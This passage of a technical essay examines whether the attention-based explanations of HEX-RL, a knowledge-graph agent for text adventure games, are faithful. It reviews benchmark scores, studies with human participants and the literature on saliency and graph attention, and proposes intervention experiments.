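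The agent weighted the sub-graphs almost equally. Equal attention would give each a weight of 0.25. In the tree, the weights were all between 0.248 and 0.251, whichever method Xu and colleagues used, and over the first 14 steps of the game they stayed between 0.237 and 0.263. Individual entries may have had very different weights that balanced out in the totals, but at the sub-graph level the agent did not clearly favour any kind of fact.

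Xu and colleagues also trained versions of SHA-KG without parts of the mechanism. The agent learned somewhat more slowly in some games, including *zork1*, when it lacked the sub-graphs. When it lacked the full graph, it did well in two of the five games they tested, including *zork1*, but failed in the other three. The value of each type of sub-graph also varied by game.

### What HEX-RL changed

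The most visible change is in the extracted facts. SHA-KG extracted triples with a general tool and a few rules. In the tree, this produced more than a dozen versions of the player's position, such as (you, in, about 10 feet nestled among branches), which would not have been helpful as explanations. ALBERT's answers are shorter and include attributes such as "interactable". SHA-KG had no separate sub-graph for attributes. Its four sub-graphs covered connections between rooms, objects in the current room, objects the player held, and facts not connected to "you".

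Peng and colleagues say that SHA-KG averages attention over large parts of the graph and can't identify a specific fact. The criticism is fair for facts, but Xu and colleagues did use weights from inside the graph attention networks to highlight the three highest-weighted nodes in each sub-graph. Peng and colleagues also say that SHA-KG doesn't use relations, whereas Xu and colleagues describe dividing their graph by relation type. HEX-RL's main advance in explanation is therefore to attach a readable fact to a highly scored node and write it as a sentence.

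### Scores on nine games

To show that an agent can explain itself without playing worse, Peng and colleagues compared HEX-RL with four other agents trained by the same reinforcement learning method. LSTM-A2C reads only the text. KG-A2C has a knowledge graph built by rules, SHA-KG adds hierarchical attention to such a graph, and Q\*BERT builds its graph by answering questions but has no hierarchical attention. The table gives average scores over 100 games at the end of training. The HEX-RL scores are for a version that was also rewarded for adding new facts to its graph.

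| Game | LSTM-A2C | KG-A2C | SHA-KG | Q\*BERT | HEX-RL | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zork1* | 27 | 34 | 33.6 | 35 | 30.2 | 350 |
| *library* | 8.2 | 14.3 | 10.0 | 18 | 13.8 | 30 |
| *detective* | 141 | 207.9 | 246.1 | 274 | 276.9 | 360 |
| *balances* | 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 10.0 | 51 |
| *pentari* | 50.4 | 50.7 | 48.2 | 50 | 44.7 | 70 |
| *ztuu* | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 100 |
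| *ludicorp* | 14.4 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 18 | 17.6 | 150 |
| *deephome* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 |
| *temple* | 8 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8 | 7.6 | 35 |
| Average share of maximum | 22.6% | 27.3% | 27.2% | 30.8% | 28.2% | 100% |

HEX-RL does better on average than every agent except Q\*BERT. Peng and colleagues judge it significantly better than Q\*BERT on one game, worse on two and comparable on six. They also point out that HEX-RL had the highest peak scores during training, averaging 35.8% of the maximum compared with 34.9% for Q\*BERT. Peak scores are a weaker measure than average scores because a single lucky game can raise them. When game points were the only reward, HEX-RL's average share of the maximum fell to 27.2%.

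The comparison with SHA-KG is doubtful. In six of the eight games that both papers cover, Peng and colleagues list the average score that Xu and colleagues reported for SHA-KG as its *highest* score, and the averages they list are often lower. With Xu and colleagues' averages, SHA-KG's share of the maximum is about 33%, well above HEX-RL's 28.2%. But Xu and colleagues trained SHA-KG for a million steps, compared with 100,000 for HEX-RL, so using their averages may be unfair to HEX-RL.

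The benefit of the knowledge graph varies by game. HEX-RL's average share is 5.6 percentage points higher than that of the agent that reads only the text, but about three quarters of that gap comes from *detective*. The two agents score the same on *balances* and *deephome*, and the text-only agent does better on *pentari* and *temple*. In *zork1*, HEX-RL earns 30.2 points and the text-only agent earns 27. All the agents earn only about a tenth of the available points in that game, so their explanations mostly concern its opening scenes.

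### Explanations from whole games

Attention can at most show what the agent used at the current step, not what an action is for when the benefit comes later. In *zork1*, the player has to pick up a lamp early in the game, which earns no points, and needs it much later to cross a dark place. Attention to a fact about the lamp would not explain why the agent took it.

Peng and colleagues therefore added a second kind of explanation, based on records of whole games. When the agent is at the foot of the tree and issues the command "go up", its attention-based explanation is "I am in the Forest Path now" and "trees are interactable". The whole-game explanation is that the agent must go up to take the egg. Participants in Peng and colleagues' study found that whole-game explanations made the agent's goals clearer, but these explanations don't depend on attention to find the purpose of an action.

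After training, the agent plays 300 games and saves every step. To explain step A, it looks for later steps that depended on A, using three filters in turn.

**The Bayesian filter** estimates how often the agent had taken step A in games that included a later step B:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × C(A) / C(B)

where C counts how many times a step occurs. Suppose the agent takes the egg in 200 games and opens it in 80 of those, and never opens it without taking it. Then P(B | A) is 0.4, and P(A | B) is 0.4 × 200 / 80 = 1. The filter keeps B if this probability is above 0.5. Working back from the end of the game, it builds a chain of steps that seem to depend on one another.

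A high probability doesn't prove that B needed A. If the agent opened the mailbox at the start of every game, the probability that it had opened the mailbox before opening the egg would also be 1, although the two actions are unrelated. The other filters may remove some of these false connections.

**The language model filter** uses CALM, a version of GPT-2 trained on transcripts of people playing text games. CALM receives the text and command from step A and the text from step B, and suggests 20 commands. The filter keeps B only if the agent's command at B is among them. This favours steps that a human player might have taken.

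**The semantic filter** keeps B if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the two commands mention the same object
- the two knowledge graphs contain the same entity
- the steps happen in the same place
- the step earns a reward, or the critic's prediction for it is far from zero.

Taken literally, the second condition would let almost any pair of steps through, because the player appears in graph after graph.

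The filters work well in one game of *zork1*, where the agent needed five commands to get from the kitchen to the egg and the explanation keeps only "up" and "take egg". They fail in another, where the agent wandered through the forest and around the house before opening a window. There, the explanation keeps only "open window" out of eight commands. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the many routes to the window, since no single step on the way is necessary.

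An example from *library*, which they present as a success, also leaves out an important step. The agent's goal was to take a book from a locked room. It unlocked the door with a key, went into another room and came back, opened the door, went in and took the book. The explanation includes opening the door, going in and taking the book, but omits unlocking the door. These explanations should capture earlier steps like this one, because the agent could not have reached the book without it.

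## Did the attended facts drive the agent's actions?

Peng and colleagues claim that HEX-RL's explanations point to the facts that most influenced its actions. They evaluated these step-by-step explanations by asking people which they preferred.

### What people thought of the explanations

They recruited 40 people online, most of them unfamiliar with the games. The participants read a description of *zork1*, *library* or *balances*, answered questions about it and played a demonstration game. Each then compared ten pairs of explanations from a pool of 60. In each pair, one explanation came from the knowledge graph, and the other was the piece of the game's text that had received the most attention. Participants saw the agent's situation and its command, and chose the explanation that

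- made them more confident that the agent had made the right choice
- expressed more human-like thinking
- made them understand why the agent had made the choice.

At least five people judged each pair, and the majority preference counted as the result. The graph explanations won on all three questions by statistically significant margins, though they did slightly less well on human-likeness. People who preferred the text explanations found them intuitive but often incoherent, and the graph explanations more robotic. The answers to the three questions were strongly correlated (0.67 to 0.89), so they may mostly reflect one general impression.

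In one pair from *library*, the agent's command was "use key". The graph explanation was "I have key" and "key is interactable", while the text explanation was "The shelves are nearly bare". People would understandably prefer the graph explanation, but they might have liked it just as much if a program had ignored attention and picked any facts that mentioned the key. The study did not test this.

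The participants could not see how the agent had chosen its command, so their answers measure plausibility. The appendices give more detail on the training settings, sentence templates and human studies, but report no experiment that changes a fact or an attention weight and reruns the policy.

It is also unclear where the text explanations come from. Peng and colleagues say the explanations come from a baseline without a knowledge graph, but the attention weights they name are from HEX-RL's first level and depend on the full graph. If the same agent produced both explanations, people's preference for the key over the shelves can't show which one affected the command.

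Many methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents have less evidence behind them than HEX-RL. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) found that only 55 of 238 papers had tested their method on users. The survey distinguishes faithfulness, which it calls fidelity, from user satisfaction, and HEX-RL's study measured something close to user satisfaction.

### Can people predict the model?

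A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran such a test with 180 people and a network that identifies birds in photographs. One of nine groups saw only images and the network's predictions, and each of the others also saw explanations from one of eight methods. The participants then judged which images the network would classify correctly.

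Five of the methods produced heat maps of the image. People who saw these did not predict the network's decisions significantly better than people who saw no explanation. People did significantly better with TCAV, which explains a prediction through concepts such as stripes, and with counterfactual explanations, which show what change to the image would have led to another label. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on average, and that of the three other methods between 6.1 and 7.4.

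The paper's title refers to attention, but Akula and Zhu use the word to mean heat maps from methods such as LIME and SmoothGrad. The network they tested, VGG-16, has no attention step, so their results don't show that attention weights fail as explanations. They also assumed, based on earlier studies, that the heat maps were faithful. If they were, the results show that a faithful explanation can still be of little use to people.

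HEX-RL's explanations name objects and attributes, so they may resemble TCAV's concepts more than heat maps. In a similar test, people could read the game's text and the explanation, then try to predict the hidden command. "Egg is interactable" probably wouldn't help them much, because it fits both "open egg" and "take egg". Even accurate predictions wouldn't prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random highlights showed.

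### Did the chosen facts "most influence" the action?

Q\*BERT scored slightly better than HEX-RL without hierarchical attention. HEX-RL may still rely on its attention, but its scores aren't evidence that it does.

The agent's design also allows the sub-graph attention to have little effect, because the query reaches the policy directly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy scores each command by adding the effects of the query and the attended sub-graphs. The query adds 3.0 to the score for "take egg", and the attended facts add 0.2. The only other command, "go down", always scores 1.0. After a softmax, the probability of "take egg" is about 0.90 with the attended facts and 0.88 without them.

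| What the policy receives | Score for "take egg" | Probability of "take egg" |
|---|---|---|
| Query and attended facts | 3.2 | 0.90 |
| Query only | 3.0 | 0.88 |
| Attended facts only | 0.2 | 0.31 |

The agent would take the egg even without the attended facts, which raise the probability of that action by only two percentage points. Yet (egg, is, interactable) could receive nearly all the attention within the sub-graphs, and the agent would then print it as the reason for taking the egg.

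The fact could still matter through the full graph, which helps form the query. Suppose it contributes 1.5 of the 3.0 points from the query and the 0.2 from the sub-graphs. Deleting it everywhere would lower the score to 1.5 and the probability to 0.62. The explanation would then name a fact that mattered, but most of its influence would have come through the query, which the sub-graph weights don't measure.

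The graph mask is another such route, since it rules out "take egg" if the egg isn't in the full graph. Any fact that puts the egg in the graph prevents this, regardless of how much attention the fact receives.

The attention scores also don't show whether a fact favoured the chosen command over the alternatives. Suppose that without the fact that the egg is interactable, "take egg" scores 3.0 and "open egg" scores 1.0. If the fact adds 0.2 to the first and 0.5 to the second, the probability of "take egg" falls from 0.88 to 0.85, even though its score rose. The fact could still have a high attention score, and the printed explanation would look the same as if the fact had made "take egg" more likely.

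Whether an explanation is faithful also doesn't depend on whether the fact in it is true. The apparently false fact "I have bottle" may have caused the agent to open the bottle, if the agent had learned to open things it believed it was carrying. The explanation would then be faithful, and it would help a developer find the mistake. The fact "egg is interactable" is true but may have had no effect on the agent's action. People who judge explanations by how sensible they sound could get both cases wrong.

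### The best case for attention

A knowledge graph has a clear advantage over a language model's hidden states because its facts are readable units. Someone can delete (egg, is, interactable), or replace the egg with a lamp, and know what has changed. Removing one word's information from a hidden state that mixes several words is much harder. The graph attention networks later mix neighbouring facts, but their input graph is still readable and easy to change.

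A designer can also make attention a bottleneck that information has to pass through to reach the policy. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) did this for agents that play Atari games in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. A vision network turns each screen into a grid of 27 by 20 vectors. The agent uses its memory from the previous step to form four queries, and each query produces one attention-weighted sum over the grid. The policy receives these sums, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward, so the sums are its only source of information about the current screen.

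The queries reach the policy directly in both the Atari agent and HEX-RL. The Atari agent's queries depend only on what happened before the current screen, while HEX-RL's query contains the current text and graph.

The bottleneck did not make the agent play badly. Its median score across 57 games was 407% of the human score, compared with 285% for a network without the bottleneck. Mott and colleagues also tested whether the attention maps showed what the agent was using:

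- In *Seaquest*, where the player controls a submarine, they added a fish to the image at a time and place that never occurred in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish was not part of the real game, so it survived, and the agent turned back and fired again.
- In four games, they set every attention weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero and rescaled the rest. The agent's performance did not get worse.
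- In *Ms. Pacman*, they blurred one small area of the screen at a time and measured how much the policy changed. The areas with the largest effects corresponded well with the attention maps.

The second test is good evidence that the agent didn't need the parts of the screen with little attention. The fish example is striking, but it is only one case, and adding the fish changed both the attention and the input. The maps also can't be complete explanations, as Mott and colleagues acknowledge. The vision network has a memory of earlier screens and mixes nearby areas, so a vector in the grid may contain information from somewhere else.

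Leaving the query out of HEX-RL's final sum would create a similar bottleneck, since the policy would then receive only the attended sub-graphs. But the query would still determine a separate weight for every entry of every sub-graph's vector, and these weights could carry a good deal of information about the text. A stricter design would use one weight per fact and apply it before the graph networks mix the facts. The graph mask would also have to be removed, or kept the same during any test.

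### Correcting for the path through the graph

Even if the sub-graphs determined the action, the agent would still need to work out which facts had shaped their vectors. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes GATT for this kind of problem, a method that scores the links in a graph by their influence on one target node.

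The usual approach is to average a link's attention weights over the layers. But a weight in an early layer only matters if later layers carry the information to the target. GATT therefore finds every path by which information can cross the link and reach the target, multiplies the link's weight by the later weights on the path, and adds up the results. For a link from node i to node j, a target v and L layers, the score is

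φᵥ(i → j) = Σₘ [A_L × A_{L−1} × … × A_{m+1}]ᵥⱼ × [Aₘ]ⱼᵢ

where the sum covers layers m = 1 to L, and [Aₘ]ⱼᵢ is the weight that node j gives to node i in layer m. When m is the last layer, there are no later weights to multiply, so the first factor is 1 if j is the target and 0 otherwise.

In their example, a network has two layers, and a link runs from a neighbour straight to the target. In the first layer, the target gives the neighbour a weight of 0.9. In the second layer, it gives the neighbour and itself 0.25 each. The neighbour's information can arrive directly in the second layer, or arrive in the first layer and stay at the target. The score is

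(1 × 0.25) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.475

Averaging the two weights would give 0.575. If another link, from a more distant node to the *neighbour*, has a weight of 0.9 in both layers, averaging gives it 0.9 and ranks it above the direct link. GATT gives it only 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, because its information has to pass through the neighbour to reach the target.

Shin and colleagues tested the scores on seven datasets, mostly networks of scientific papers that cite one another. They picked 100 random target nodes in each dataset, set the attention score of one link at a time to zero before the softmax, and measured how much the model's confidence dropped. The table gives the correlation between this drop and the link's score in two-layer networks. GAT is the graph attention network that HEX-RL uses, and GATv2 is a later version.

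| Dataset | GAT, GATT | GAT, averaging | GATv2, GATT | GATv2, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

For GAT, the correction makes a large difference, and multiplying by the later weights matters more as networks get deeper. In three-layer GATs on Pubmed, the correlation was 0.85 with GATT, 0.42 when the method summed a link's weights without this multiplication, and 0.06 with averaging.

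For GATv2, the correlations are weak with either method, although GATT still predicted fairly well whether the model's answer would change. Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable" with the right calculation, but that conclusion is too general given these results.

The test also measures the effect of changing attention to a fact, which is narrower than the fact's importance. Zero has no special meaning as a softmax score, so resetting a link's score to zero would increase its weight if the original score was negative. Since GATT combines attention weights, it should predict the effect of changing attention better than the effect of deleting a fact.

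In HEX-RL, GATT could help determine whether "treasure" or "openable" contributed more to the vector for "egg". It wouldn't show whether that contribution favoured the command, because all its scores are positive. It also couldn't correct for information that reaches the policy through the query.

### Testing explanations by changing the game

Researchers have often drawn conclusions about game-playing agents without testing those conclusions. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that seem to matter. Only three of the claims had additional experimental support, and none of the nine based on attention had any.

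They then tested three popular kinds of claim by changing the games. Their saliency maps were based on gradients, blurring or object masking, so the experiments don't test attention weights. But the claims, like HEX-RL's explanations, give a reason for an action based on what a map highlights.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the wall sideways, the highlighting did not follow the gap as it should have.

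In *Amidar*, a maze game, the maps highlighted the on-screen score. Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with a fixed number, random numbers, a falling number or occasional zeros. The agent earned less reward, so the score did affect it, as the maps suggested. But the amount of highlighting on the score stayed almost the same, even though some changes reduced the reward much more than others. The highlighting therefore didn't show how the agent used the score.

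Measurements over 1,000 frames of *Amidar* showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly the saliency map highlighted it. Moving the enemies also had almost no effect on the highlighting. To people watching the game, enemies had seemed to stand out more when they were close to the player, as if the agent was watching for danger.

Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds that people need to test saliency maps. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typically make these maps for one trained agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. The paper instead follows the maps over time, compares agents with different rewards and learning methods, and links the maps to experiments on behaviour.

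*STAR* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the hidden states of a robot-control model while it runs. The attention maps in three late layers looked similar with and without the adjustment, and the share of attention on the object the robot had to handle also stayed close to its original value. An agent's hidden states can evidently change in ways its attention maps don't show.

*Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) reports a more positive result for an agent that selects regions of an image as evidence. Masking the exact region the agent had used raised its Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, by 0.029. This is direct evidence that the region affected the agent's decisions, but finding out whether it was the most important region would require masking others of the same size for comparison.

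The same attention mechanism may also be faithful in one setting but not in another. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) studies systems that detect fake speech. It found a correlation between attention and the effect of interventions of 0.62 for replayed recordings, but −0.28 (not statistically significant) for artificially generated speech. The attention maps were stable in both cases, so their stability did not indicate faithfulness. For HEX-RL, a good result in *zork1* would not show that attention is also faithful in *library*.

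### Experiments on HEX-RL

The most direct experiment would delete the fact in an explanation and run the policy again from the same saved state. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a similar standard for robots that write out their reasoning before they act. It defines the reasoning as mechanistically faithful only if it is part of the causal process that produces the action, which can only be verified by intervening. In HEX-RL, the fact behind an explanation could be part of that process, but the printed sentence can't be, because a template produces it for the reader.

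A fact can reach the policy by several routes, so one deletion isn't enough.

| Change | What a large effect on the command would show |
|---|---|
| Delete the fact from its sub-graph | The fact matters through the sub-graph attention |
| Delete it from the full graph as well | The fact matters by some route through the graph |
| Remove the same information from the game's text too | The information matters, whether it comes from the text or the graph |
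| Keep the fact but remove its object from the graph mask | The command depends on the mask |

The mask should stay unchanged in the first three experiments. Otherwise, deleting every fact about the egg would make "take egg" impossible, and the test would seem to confirm the explanation even if the policy had ignored those facts.

The experiment should measure how much the probabilities of all valid commands change, not only whether the agent's choice changes. It should also compare the effect of deleting the chosen fact with the effects of deleting random facts and other facts about the same object. If deleting (egg, in, nest) has as much effect as deleting (egg, is, interactable), the agent may need to know that there is an egg but not that it is interactable.

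Replacing a fact would test the explanation more specifically. If the agent takes the egg because it is interactable, it should be less likely to take it when the graph gives that attribute to the nest instead. Changing the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues did, would keep the text and the graph consistent. They warn that their method would not work well for repeated changes when the agent has a memory. HEX-RL's text encoder has a memory, so each experiment should make a single change and then start again from a saved state.

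*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for faithful scores. The scores must predict the effects of interventions, and the interventions must be of a kind the model was trained to handle. HEX-RL may partly meet the second condition, because its graph starts small in every game and grows as the agent explores, and its question-answering model sometimes misses facts. Peng and colleagues also used "graph dropout" at a rate of 0.2 in training, which may have hidden parts of the graph from the policy, but they don't say exactly what it removed.

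A second experiment would test the weights instead of the facts, by giving each of the four sub-graphs a weight of 0.25 in every entry. If the trained agent still chose the same commands, the attention would not be selecting the facts that mattered. This is plausible, because the total weights on SHA-KG's sub-graphs were already close to 0.25 in its published log. A third experiment would remove the attended sub-graphs, so that the policy received only the query. This would show whether HEX-RL resembles the example in which the sub-graphs added 0.2 and the query added 3.0. The query alone might be an unfamiliar input for the policy, so it would be useful to compare this with replacing the attended sub-graphs by their average across many states.

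Retraining the agent with uniform weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with their classifiers, would show only whether an agent needs this attention to play well. Q\*BERT's scores suggest it doesn't, but that agent differs from this one in other ways too.

The last experiment would compare agents trained from different random seeds. Peng and colleagues report scores from five independent runs, so they may already have the agents they need. Researchers would put all five agents in the same situations and look at cases where they choose the same command. If the agents' explanations contained different facts, either the agents had learned to choose the command for different reasons or some of the explanations were wrong. Deleting the fact in each agent's explanation would help distinguish these possibilities. If one agent's explanation was the nest and another's was the egg's attribute, and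 each agent changed its command only when its own fact was deleted, both explanations could be faithful.
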